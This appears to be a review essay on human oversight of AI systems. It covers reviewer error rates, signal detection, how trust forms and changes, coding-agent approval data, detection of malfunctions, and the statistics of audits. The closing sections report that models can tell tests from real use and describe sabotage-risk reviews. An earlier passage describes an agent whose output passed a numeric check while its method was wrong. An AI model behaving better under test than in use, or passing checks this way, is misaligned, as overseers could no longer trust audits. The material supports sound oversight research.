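# Expectations and workload in human review of AI systems

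## What reviewers and auditors of AI systems do, and how their errors are counted

Human review of AI systems means checking what a system produces or does and stepping in when the system is wrong. Hospitals, banks and software companies practise it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Lawyers and researchers usually call it human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberate monitoring of a system's operation and output by one or more people, who intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. They measure its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a person's presence alone is not enough.

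Reviewers check an AI system's individual outputs or actions, before or after they take effect, while auditors judge the whole system from tests, records and documents. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) divides reviewers and auditors into those who know the subject matter and those trained specifically to detect AI failures.

### A radiologist, a developer and a laboratory team

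Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist checking a CT scan of the head for acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding). An AI tool has already highlighted suspect regions and attached a probability of bleeding. The radiologist compares the highlights with the image, decides quickly, and can override the tool. A mistake can leave bleeding untreated or put the patient through an unnecessary intervention. A senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a slow change in the tool's accuracy.

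The developer works with an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans a task and carries out the steps with tools such as a file editor or a command line. Before certain actions the agent stops and displays an approval prompt, a request for permission to carry out one action. The radiologist can see the scan, while the developer sees a line of code and must predict what it will do. The agent's makers choose how often the prompts appear. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so even a highly capable agent can stop before every step. It grades autonomy by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer.

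*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a July primer from the research institute Data & Society, reports on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team of biologists and computer scientists audits AI agents. The team wants to know whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary laboratory analysis in a way that scientists would accept. It writes repeatable tasks, runs the agents under fixed conditions, and then reads the outputs, logs and traces (records of the steps each agent took).

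One task used video of fruit flies near a small light that switched on and off. The agent had to work out each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies. Its numbers fell within the permitted tolerance, so a check of the output alone would have passed it. The team had to go through the run to find that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

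### Checking afterwards, watching in real time, and steering

Passi and Singh sort oversight by when it happens. Steering comes before the run and consists of setting limits, permissions and instructions. Real-time monitoring means following the agent while it works, often with points at which a person must approve before it continues. Post-hoc auditing comes after the run, when someone reconstructs what the agent did and corrects it. They also count a user checking one finished answer as auditing, so their term covers more than the auditor's role. A developer can do all three in an afternoon by choosing which commands need approval (steering), answering the approval prompts (monitoring) and reading through the changed files at the end (post-hoc auditing).

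Reviewers most commonly check an AI system's work afterwards, which can require a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite an example from a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to produce two city names.

The mistake is also rarely where the reader starts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the original fault. In the median run, the fault entered 18% of the way through, and the gap between the fault and its visible symptom covered 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. These figures need some care because a language model did the annotation.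 The sample also contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often runs fail. Still, the findings support watching during the run, since a person who knew what to look for could often have seen the contradiction in time.

Knowing what to look for is the hard part. In another of the laboratory's tasks, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as planted or swinging. The lead researcher's quick check was a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines do not rise and fall in opposition, an earlier step has gone wrong. But the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, and an agent that passes data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame. The legs on the plot still alternate after such a shift, so a reviewer who relies on that plot will catch gross errors but miss this one.

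Steering avoids some of this by ruling out failures in advance, but the user has to guess where the agent will go wrong before it starts. The laboratory team argued over how much method to write into its prompts. With a sparse prompt, the agent had to supply the method, which revealed its assumptions. With a full one, the supervisor worried that the team would "smuggle a solution" into the test and then credit the agent with it. For an ordinary user, spelling out every detail removes the reason for delegating. Passi and Singh present these as cases from fieldwork, without error rates. The scientists they watched were testing agents, which probably made them more suspicious than people who simply want the job done.

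### How far deployed agents depend on people

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. It kept the survey answers of the 86 people whose systems were in production or pilot use, and found that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation, meaning that domain experts, operators or end users check whether outputs are correct.

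That figure is a rough estimate. Only 31 respondents answered the question, and about 23 of them reported human checking. They could tick several methods, so it was not necessarily their main one. With so few answers, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from just under 60% to about 85%. Pan and colleagues also recruited respondents largely through their own professional networks, and they ask readers not to treat the percentages as fixed prevalence estimates.

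Some teams (52% in the survey) use a second language model to judge the agent's output, and every interviewed team that did so also kept human reviewers. At two of them, the judging model gives each response a confidence score. These teams escalate low-scoring responses to an expert, and experts also review a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Another team's agent recommends actions for keeping software services running, and engineers carry them out. Of 60 survey respondents, 68% reported that their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% reported fewer than five. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers). The laboratory team's way of auditing seems to be the exception, and reviewers who see one output after another do most of the checking.

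### Expectation, trust and reliance

An expectation is what a person believes the system will do on a given kind of case, including how often it will be wrong. Trust is the attitude that the system will do its job when the person cannot fully check it. Reliance is whether the person accepts, checks or overrides the output. In everyday talk, people use "trust" for all three. This usually does no harm, because someone who expects few errors also tends to trust the system and accept its output.

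However, reliance can change even when expectations and trust do not. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. The operators relied on the control system less when no manager was there, though the system was the same and presumably so were their expectations of it and their trust in it. Bainbridge's explanation has little to do with doubts about the machine. Operators who keep up the skill of running the plant know they can take over, and without that skill the job is both very boring and very responsible. A researcher who had only the switch settings would have concluded that the operators had lost trust in the system. This is one anecdote, however, and nobody asked the operators what they expected.

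Reviewers who accept every output of an AI system may not expect every output to be correct. *Believing or doubting*, from the French data protection authority CNIL, describes a court case about a bank whose employees always followed an automated credit score. The court concluded that their part in the decision was not meaningful. The employees may have thought the score excellent, or they may have lacked the time or authority to disagree. A log of approvals and overrides would look the same in each case, because it records only whether reviewers relied on the system. Their expectations have to be measured separately, for example by asking them how many errors they think the next hundred items contain.

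### Hits, misses and false alarms

Every reviewed item is either correct or wrong, and the reviewer either flags it or lets it pass. Flagging a wrong item is a hit, letting one pass is a miss, and flagging a correct item is a false alarm. The base rate is the share of items that are wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong items that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items they flag.

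Suppose a reviewer checks 400 items a day, 1% of which are wrong, and catches 75% of the wrong items but also flags 5% of the correct ones.

| | Reviewer flags | Reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong items | 3 hits | 1 miss | 4 |
| Correct items | about 20 false alarms | about 376 | 396 |
| Total | about 23 | about 377 | 400 |

The reviewer catches three of the four errors but also flags about 20 of the 396 correct items, so only 3 of about 23 flags, or 13%, are right. The share is this low, despite a false-alarm rate of only 5%, because correct items far outnumber errors. On a worse system, in which 10% of the items were wrong, a reviewer with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate would make 30 correct flags and 18 false ones, so well over half the flags would be right.

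Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a reviewer's performance here. The reviewer in the example judges about 379 of 400 items correctly, or 95%, which is lower than the 99% someone would score by approving everything unread.

Counting reviewers' errors requires knowing which items are wrong. In the fly task, a team member who flagged the agent's run would have raised a false alarm judging by the final numbers, but scored a hit judging by the method. An experimenter can decide in advance what counts as an error. In daily work this often stays undecided, and nobody learns what the reviewers missed.

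### Sensitivity and criterion

Two reviewers with different catch rates may differ in skill, or only in how readily they flag items. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions on noisy evidence, separates the two. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell wrong items from right ones, and the criterion is how much evidence the reviewer requires before flagging an item. The theory's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives medical tests and verdicts of guilt as examples, along with detecting faint stimuli.

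In the standard version of the theory, each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. The amounts for correct items form one bell curve and those for wrong items form another of the same width, further up the scale. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations, and the criterion is a cut-off on the scale. With z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate). For the reviewer above that is 0.67 − (−1.64), or about 2.3. Holding d′ there and moving only the cut-off gives the following for the same 400 items:

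| Evidence demanded | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught, of 4 | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 90% | 15% | 3.6 on average | 59 | 6% |
| As in the example | 75% | 5% | 3 | 20 | 13% |
| Much | 50% | 1% | 2 | 4 | 33% |

These reviewers are all equally able to tell errors from correct work. Which row is best depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, so it will differ between a brain haemorrhage and a typing error in an invoice. An instruction to "be more careful" may only move a reviewer up the table. Catching more errors without raising more false alarms takes higher sensitivity, which means better evidence or more skill in judging it.

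Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* uses it to analyse two online experiments in which participants validated information that an AI system had extracted. Gaube and colleagues add that a reviewer can use evidence only if the relevant cue is available and the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly. They argue that prior beliefs, experience and the perceived consequences of errors affect this interpretation. A reviewer who thinks the system nearly infallible may therefore look less closely, which lowers sensitivity, or may notice an oddity but explain it away, which amounts to a stricter criterion. A long run without errors may also make the criterion stricter.

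### Bainbridge's irony

The difficulty is older than AI. Bainbridge observed that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem either, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

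Bainbridge's more serious point holds even if the operator's attention never lapses. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) restates the irony for AI, with medical diagnosis as a typical case. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields of technology, found that the ironies had persisted through three decades in which machines became faster and more reliable.

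"Impossible" is too strong for some of today's review work. The half-hour limit comes from watching a source on which almost nothing happens, whereas the radiologist and the developer get a steady supply of separate items, each needing a decision. Checking work can also be much easier than doing it. Pan and colleagues note that software can be compiled and run against tests, so a developer need not match the agent's skill to find out that its code fails. They add that such checks are unusual. Teams that build AI agents for insurance, for instance, learn of mistakes through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients, long after the review. In such cases, Bainbridge's argument still largely holds.

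Bainbridge wrote that a person monitoring a complex process has to know what its correct behaviour would be, which takes special training or special displays. Her example was a batch process in a plant, where the variables must follow a set trajectory and a screen can show the target next to the reading. Someone reviewing a language model's answers seldom has such a target to compare them with, and has to learn what normal behaviour looks like largely from the outputs they happen to see.

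## How people learn what to expect from a model

People usually have expectations of a system before they start reviewing its work, based on a benchmark score, the vendor's web page or a colleague's recommendation. Using the system then corrects these expectations to some extent, and people apply what they learn to new tasks.

### Starting beliefs

Lee and See's review *Trust in Automation* (2004), which much later research builds on, describes three kinds of information that people can base trust on. Performance is what the system does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for. A radiologist may trust a tool that detects bleeding because it has been right for six months (performance), because its training scans came from machines like the hospital's own (process), or because its makers designed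 it for emergency head scans and the hospital uses it only for those (purpose).

Users have less information on which to base their expectations of a general-purpose language model. Few of them can judge how it arrives at an answer, and "helping with almost anything" is too broad a purpose for them to infer much about a particular task. They have to rely on its performance, which new users know only from other people's reports.

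Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They add that trust can be right on average and still be too coarse. Suppose a system reads printed invoices correctly 99% of the time and handwritten ones 60% of the time, and nine invoices in ten are printed, so its overall accuracy is 95%. A reviewer who expects 95% accuracy on every invoice will check the printed ones more than they need and the handwritten ones much too little.

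Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how much a model's reputation matters once people have used the model themselves. They varied the description people saw independently of the model they used. The study had 162 people in the United States each work with one of six language models, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Before starting, each person saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of the participants, the page described the model they were about to use. Another third saw a description of a stronger model from the same family, and the rest saw a description of a weaker one. Everyone then used their assigned model to recreate a picture, draft a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms.

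Before the first task, people who had read the flattering description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read the unflattering one rated it at 4.79. After three tasks, both groups' ratings had moved towards the model's real level, but a gap remained. The descriptions influenced frequent chatbot users as much as infrequent ones. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people used, not on what they had read about it.

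The quality of the work also did not predict how people's opinion of the model changed. Their opinion rose if the model had met their expectations and if they had become more confident working with it. Part of that result is close to circular, since someone who says a model beat their expectations will naturally rate it higher than before. Participants also probably had only their own impression of how well they had done, as many reviewers do.

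These are ratings of intelligence and usefulness from a single session, so they do not measure how many errors people expected. The description also seemed to affect reliance in the acronym task, where people who thought they had a stronger model submitted answers about twice as close to the model's wording as people who thought they had a weaker one. There was no such difference for the application message, because everyone stayed close to the model's draft.

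Fluent language may raise expectations further. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that assured prose conveys more confidence than the content deserves, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

### What a success or a failure changes

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a benchmark for how a record of successes and failures should change a belief. Suppose a person has no idea how reliable a system is and considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the expected reliability is

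(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

The person effectively starts with one success and one failure already counted. Multiplying *f* by a weight represents someone who is more affected by failures. The table compares a person who counts each failure once with one who counts it five times.

| Record | Failure counts once | Failure counts five times |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing seen yet | 50% | 50% |
| 50 successes | 51/52, or 98% | 51/52, or 98% |
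| Then one failure | 51/53, or 96% | 51/57, or 89% |
| Then 50 more successes | 101/103, or 98% | 101/107, or 94% |

The first person needs 51 successes after the failure to get back to where they were, and the second needs 255. Counting a failure five times can be reasonable, because the failure may have been expensive, or it may be the first sign that the system has changed or that the earlier tasks were unusually easy.

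Experiments on how trust changes during use have found that a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it, which supports giving failures extra weight. Guo and Yang (2021) built on this finding in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming*, where they fitted a rule of this form to people's trust ratings, with separate weights for successes and failures.

The formula gives the same final figure whether a failure comes first or last, but an early failure lowers the estimate much more when it happens. If the very first output is wrong, the person who counts failures five times drops from 50% to 14%, whereas after 50 successes the same failure takes them from 98% to 89%. Someone at 14% may stop using the system and never see the successes that would have changed their mind. Desai and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust*,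 asked people to rate their trust while they operated a robot. They found that an early drop in reliability reduced trust in a way that a questionnaire after the run did not detect, and that trust lagged behind changes in the robot's reliability.

In this calculation, a system's reputation counts as cases the user has already seen. If someone gives a vendor's claim of 96% accuracy the same weight as 100 cases they have watched themselves, they begin with 96 successes and 4 failures, and the first failure they see lowers their estimate only to 95%. The same failure can put someone who starts with a much shorter record off the system altogether.

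A more basic problem is that reviewers can count only the failures they notice. If a system is wrong on 10 of 100 outputs and a reviewer catches half of the errors, the reviewer sees 95 apparent successes and 5 failures. The formula then gives an expected reliability of 94%, although the true figure is 90%. More experience doesn't correct this, because the reviewer counts each missed error as a success. As the outputs accumulate, the estimate settles at 95%.

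### From the tasks seen to the tasks not seen

The calculation also treats all tasks as alike. Suppose a developer's 50 successes were all small bug fixes and the next job is to move a company's customer database. The formula gives 98% if that counts as the same kind of task, and 50% if it counts as a new kind, for which the developer has no record. Neither figure is much use, because the developer has to judge how well success at one task predicts success at another, and the formula has no term for that.

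Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make this judgement. They asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly, showed them a model's answer to a different question, and then asked them to estimate again. The questions came from 79 tasks in two widely used test collections, on subjects such as law, mathematics and literature, and the survey didn't name any particular model. They collected 18,972 of these before-and-after estimates.

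For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how a model answered one did not change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. A correct answer about a television comedy, for instance, should have little bearing on whether the model can do arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore steered later rounds of the survey towards pairs that were more likely to change people's minds. They also trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when a belief would change. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT correctly identified the pair that did about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a prediction based only on whether the model being judged had answered correctly. People's inferences from one task to another are therefore regular enough for a program to learn.

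One of these patterns is that people pay extra attention to failure. BERT predicted a 46% chance that a belief would change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. These percentages measure how often beliefs change, so they do not translate into a weight for the formula above. Another pattern involves difficulty. People think no better of a model's chances on a complex chemistry question after it gets a basic question about colour right, but they are more likely to revise their view of its chemistry if it gets the basic question wrong.

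This is sensible for judging people but works less well for language models. A student who can solve a hard problem can nearly always solve an easy one. In the survey, people who saw Llama-2 70B, the model under test, answer one question correctly raised their estimate of its chances on a related question, which it then got wrong. It calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of footballers swapping positions in one puzzle but failed at another with almost the same wording.

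For this reason, a model that is better on every question can be worse in use. Vafa and colleagues write performance in use as

Σ *h*(*x*) *t*(*x*),

where *t*(*x*) is 1 if the model answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it does not, and *h*(*x*) is the share of use that people give to that question. Ordinary benchmarks fix *h* in advance, but in practice people choose it according to what they believe about the model. In one of the paper's examples, a first model can do arithmetic and nothing else. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people find easier. A user who understands the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it makes no mistakes. The same user may conclude that the second model can do all mathematics and give it the three kinds of problem in, say, equal parts. It then fails on a third of them, although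 it can do everything the first model can.

Vafa and colleagues then tested eight real models. They scored how well each model's answers matched the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight, at 0.569, for a user who gives the model a question when they think it is more than 50% likely to be able to answer it. For a cautious user who requires 99%, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

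The ranking behind that conclusion is fragile. At the 99% setting, the best of the eight models scored 0.392, only 0.013 above GPT-4. The comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions, and it relied on predicted beliefs instead of actual users' choices, so this difference could easily be noise. The level of the scores is more informative. Because this setting puts so much weight on mistakes, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on questions it will get wrong. All eight models, from the weakest to GPT-4, scored just under 0.4, which means that people would, on average, give the model a little over a 60% chance of answering such questions correctly.

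Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues raised a similar concern in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They compared how difficult people found questions with how often several families of models got them wrong. Questions that were easy for people were generally easier for the models too. But even the larger and more extensively trained models had no range of easy questions where they made no errors or where people checking the answers could be sure to spot the errors. Earlier models had often avoided questions they couldn't answer, whereas later ones gave plausible wrong answers much more often. On difficult questions, human supervisors frequently overlooked these errors.

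Both changes remove something people learn from. Users can learn where a system's limits are from an evasive answer, but a plausible wrong answer looks like a success and is recorded as one. Predictable failures also help users learn those limits. Early language models got sums such as 20 + 183 wrong, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models appeared able to add 50-digit numbers, and people began to rely on them for tasks such as unit conversion, although the models still made unexpected mistakes.

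Both studies tested models that newer ones have since replaced. Zhou and colleagues also collected dozens of examples of the same problems in OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, but they describe these as anecdotal, and those models are from 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the abilities of more recent leading systems "jagged" because they match or exceed experts on standard tests in many professional and scientific subjects but still fail at some basic tasks. It also notes that pre-release tests often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice.

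So newer models are still uneven, though they may no longer fail the easy questions that tripped up the models Vafa and Zhou tested. It is much less clear whether people have learned to expect this unevenness. Vafa and colleagues thought that people's inferences might change as they came to know language models better, and called for repeated surveys to find out. Expertise may not be enough to prevent mistaken inferences. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on using language models in place of survey participants, warns that when a model's answers resemble human ones in one experiment, researchers may wrongly expect its performance to carry over to related tasks as a person's would. The paper argues this point but does not measure how often researchers make the mistake.

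Better models may make this kind of learning harder. A user who sees an error in one of every ten outputs soon learns where errors tend to occur. If only one output in a thousand has an error, most users will never see enough errors to find a pattern.

### Experienced users of a coding agent

Surveys record what people say they expect. The best available figures on what they do after hundreds of sessions with a system come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed the use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to approving everything automatically. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

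More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.

One reading is that people become complacent, watching the agent succeed again and again until they stop checking, much as the formula above climbs towards 100%. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate*, a blog post from August 2026, takes this view. It cites data from Anthropic according to which users approved 97% of requests to run a single command, and it calls the approval dialogs rubber stamps. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, gives an approval rate of 93% but considers the picture more complicated than nobody reviewing anything. An approval rate cannot show whether people are checking, because if 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a reviewer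 who reads every one carefully will also approve 97.

Anthropic interprets its data as showing a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong or needs redirecting. The company argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which does not require approving every action. It also reports that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the agent was getting better, checking it less was at least partly a correct response to the evidence.

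The rise in interruptions is evidence against the simplest account of complacency, in which people stop looking, but it doesn't show that they catch the agent's mistakes. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions by reason. In only 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If these proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupt the agent to correct or inform it in about 3% of turns.

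The comparison between new and experienced users has other weaknesses. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, so the curve may partly reflect who stayed rather than how users changed. Anthropic notes that some users may be adjusting the default setting to suit a preference they had all along. The figures also come from one company's product, used mostly for software, in late 2025 and early 2026.

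Anthropic found that when customers' own agents used its models through the API, there was some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and experienced users may be the ones who take on complex work. But people are still less involved in the tasks where the agent's actions are probably hardest to predict.

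Choosing between the two readings would require knowing how many of the agent's mistakes its users missed, which usage logs do not record. Both readings could be true of the same person, since a developer who watches a run closely enough to see that it has stalled may still miss a wrong edit in a file that nobody opened.

### When the system gets worse

Learning from a system's record makes sense only if the system stays roughly the same, but AI systems change when their makers update them or when the cases they receive change. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians would notice a system getting worse. Their 48 participants included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified every one as normal or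 abnormal with an AI system's help. The researchers told them beforehand that the system had reached 96% accuracy in validation.

The researchers had set the system's answers themselves. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the visualisation of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half gave their own classification first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their mind.

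Average accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible classifications and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants were correct only when they overruled it, which they did 58% of the time. In the first block, they did worse than the AI alone, which was right on 90% of the recordings.

After the session, 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though the system had gone from nearly always right to always wrong.

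In the last block, people who judged before seeing the AI's answer got 52% correct, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, so the standard error of the 12.5-point difference is about 7 points. The result is weak evidence that judging first does harm, and no evidence that it helped here.

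Those who judged first got about as many recordings right on their own at the end as at the beginning. In the last block they did better before seeing the AI's answer than after, so they sometimes gave up a right answer. Their confidence in their unaided judgement nevertheless fell, and the drop was already significant by the third block. Trust in the AI, which the researchers measured in both groups, had fallen significantly only by the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to blame themselves for disagreements with the AI.

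Disagreement with the AI was the physicians' best evidence, since the procedure as described had no step at which they learned the correct answer. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time unaided and makes mistakes independently of the AI. The two would disagree on about 3 of the first ten recordings, 4 or 5 of the second ten, 5 of the third and 7 or 8 of the last. Anyone who kept count would have seen a change by the end. The physicians who judged first had written down their own answer each time, so they could have counted easily. Yet only 8 of the 24 reported a decline when asked, compared with 10 of the 24 in the other group.

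Correct answers alone might not have been enough either. Suppose someone gives the advertised 96% the weight of 100 cases and then learns the correct answers for all 40 recordings, on which the AI was right 20 times. The formula puts the system's reliability at 116/140, or 83%, just after it has been wrong ten times in a row. Old cases count as much as new ones, so the better the earlier record, the longer the estimate takes to reflect a breakdown. To notice a breakdown in time, a person has to give recent cases more weight or ask whether the system has changed.

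The experiment does not show how often this happens in a hospital. The participants had no patient in front of them, and only about a tenth worked in cardiology. The decline always ran in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. Because the last block combined wrong answers with mismatched pictures, Schlicker and colleagues cannot tell which of the two produced the result in that block. A real malfunction might be subtler or intermittent, and so harder to spot than a fall from 90% to zero within 40 recordings. The researchers think that hospitals and developers, who can track a system's outputs across many patients, may be better placed to notice a malfunction than a physician treating one patient at a time.

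## What an auditor can conclude from a sample of tests

Unlike a physician treating one patient, an auditor can look at hundreds of outputs together. But the auditor often sees them before the system goes into use, or sees only a small part of what it does, and has to infer the rest. The auditor first decides whether the system failed in each transcript. The next step, working out plausible failure rates from the number of failures, is the only one that is a calculation. To predict how often the system will fail in use, the auditor must also assume that real tasks resemble the tests, that the system behaves the same way in both, and that it won't be changed after testing.

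### The rule of three

Suppose a system passes all of *n* independent tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean record very unlikely, so the auditor looks for the highest rate that would still produce one 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

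*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an auditor finds no failures in n transcripts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean transcripts, the bound is 1%. If each transcript records one action and the system takes 100,000 actions a day in use, that bound corresponds to 1,000 failures a day.

The bound describes how bad the system could be without making the clean record surprising. For someone who starts with no idea how reliable the system is, the best guess after 300 successes is the expected failure rate given by the formula for learning from successes and failures, which is 1/302, or about 330 failures a day. The bound matters more than this estimate when a single failure does serious harm.

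| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day still possible, at 100,000 actions | Chance that a system failing once in 1,000 actions passes every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | almost none |

A system that would fail 100 times a day therefore passes an audit of 300 tests about three times in four. If the auditor finds one failure in the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%. After the developer fixes that failure, the auditor needs new tests to bring the bound back down to 1%, because the developer has now fitted the system to the original 300.

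The bound also depends on what counts as one test. If each transcript covers a session of 50 actions, the 1% applies to sessions, and a single bad action may be enough to make a session a failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) includes an evaluation that ran each model through 12 scenarios five times. If a model had passed all 60 runs, the rule would give a bound of 5%. But if the model's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, the repeats add little. The auditor then has closer to 12 independent tests, and the model could still fail in up to about 22% of scenarios. The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. A missed failure counts as a pass and makes the bound too low.

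### Tests that do not resemble use

The bound applies to real use only if the tests are like a random sample of real tasks. Auditors seldom have such a sample, because they usually write tests for failures they already have in mind.

If 5% of the actions in use are of a kind that no test covers, an auditor with 300 clean tests can conclude that at most 1% of the other 95% will fail, but all of the untested 5% might fail. The upper limit is then 5,950 failures a day instead of 1,000. A million more tests of the kinds already covered would lower it only to about 5,000.

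Small differences between tests and use can matter too. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper on which safety claims hold up when models behave differently under test, cites work by the UK AI Security Institute on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the prompt was phrased as a question. An auditor who tests mostly with questions could be badly wrong about users who mostly make statements, even after running many tests.

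A record of real use avoids this problem, and auditors rely on it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That reasoning is sound for failures that would make the news, but weeks without an incident are much weaker evidence about failures that nobody would notice. METR itself pointed to some minor misaligned behaviours that Anthropic's pre-release assessment had not caught.

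### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It can make an audit unreliable because a model that behaves better in tests than in real use can pass any number of tests and still behave badly once deployed.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. Each model read 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether its purpose was to get a useful output or to assess the model. The score was how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best in its family.

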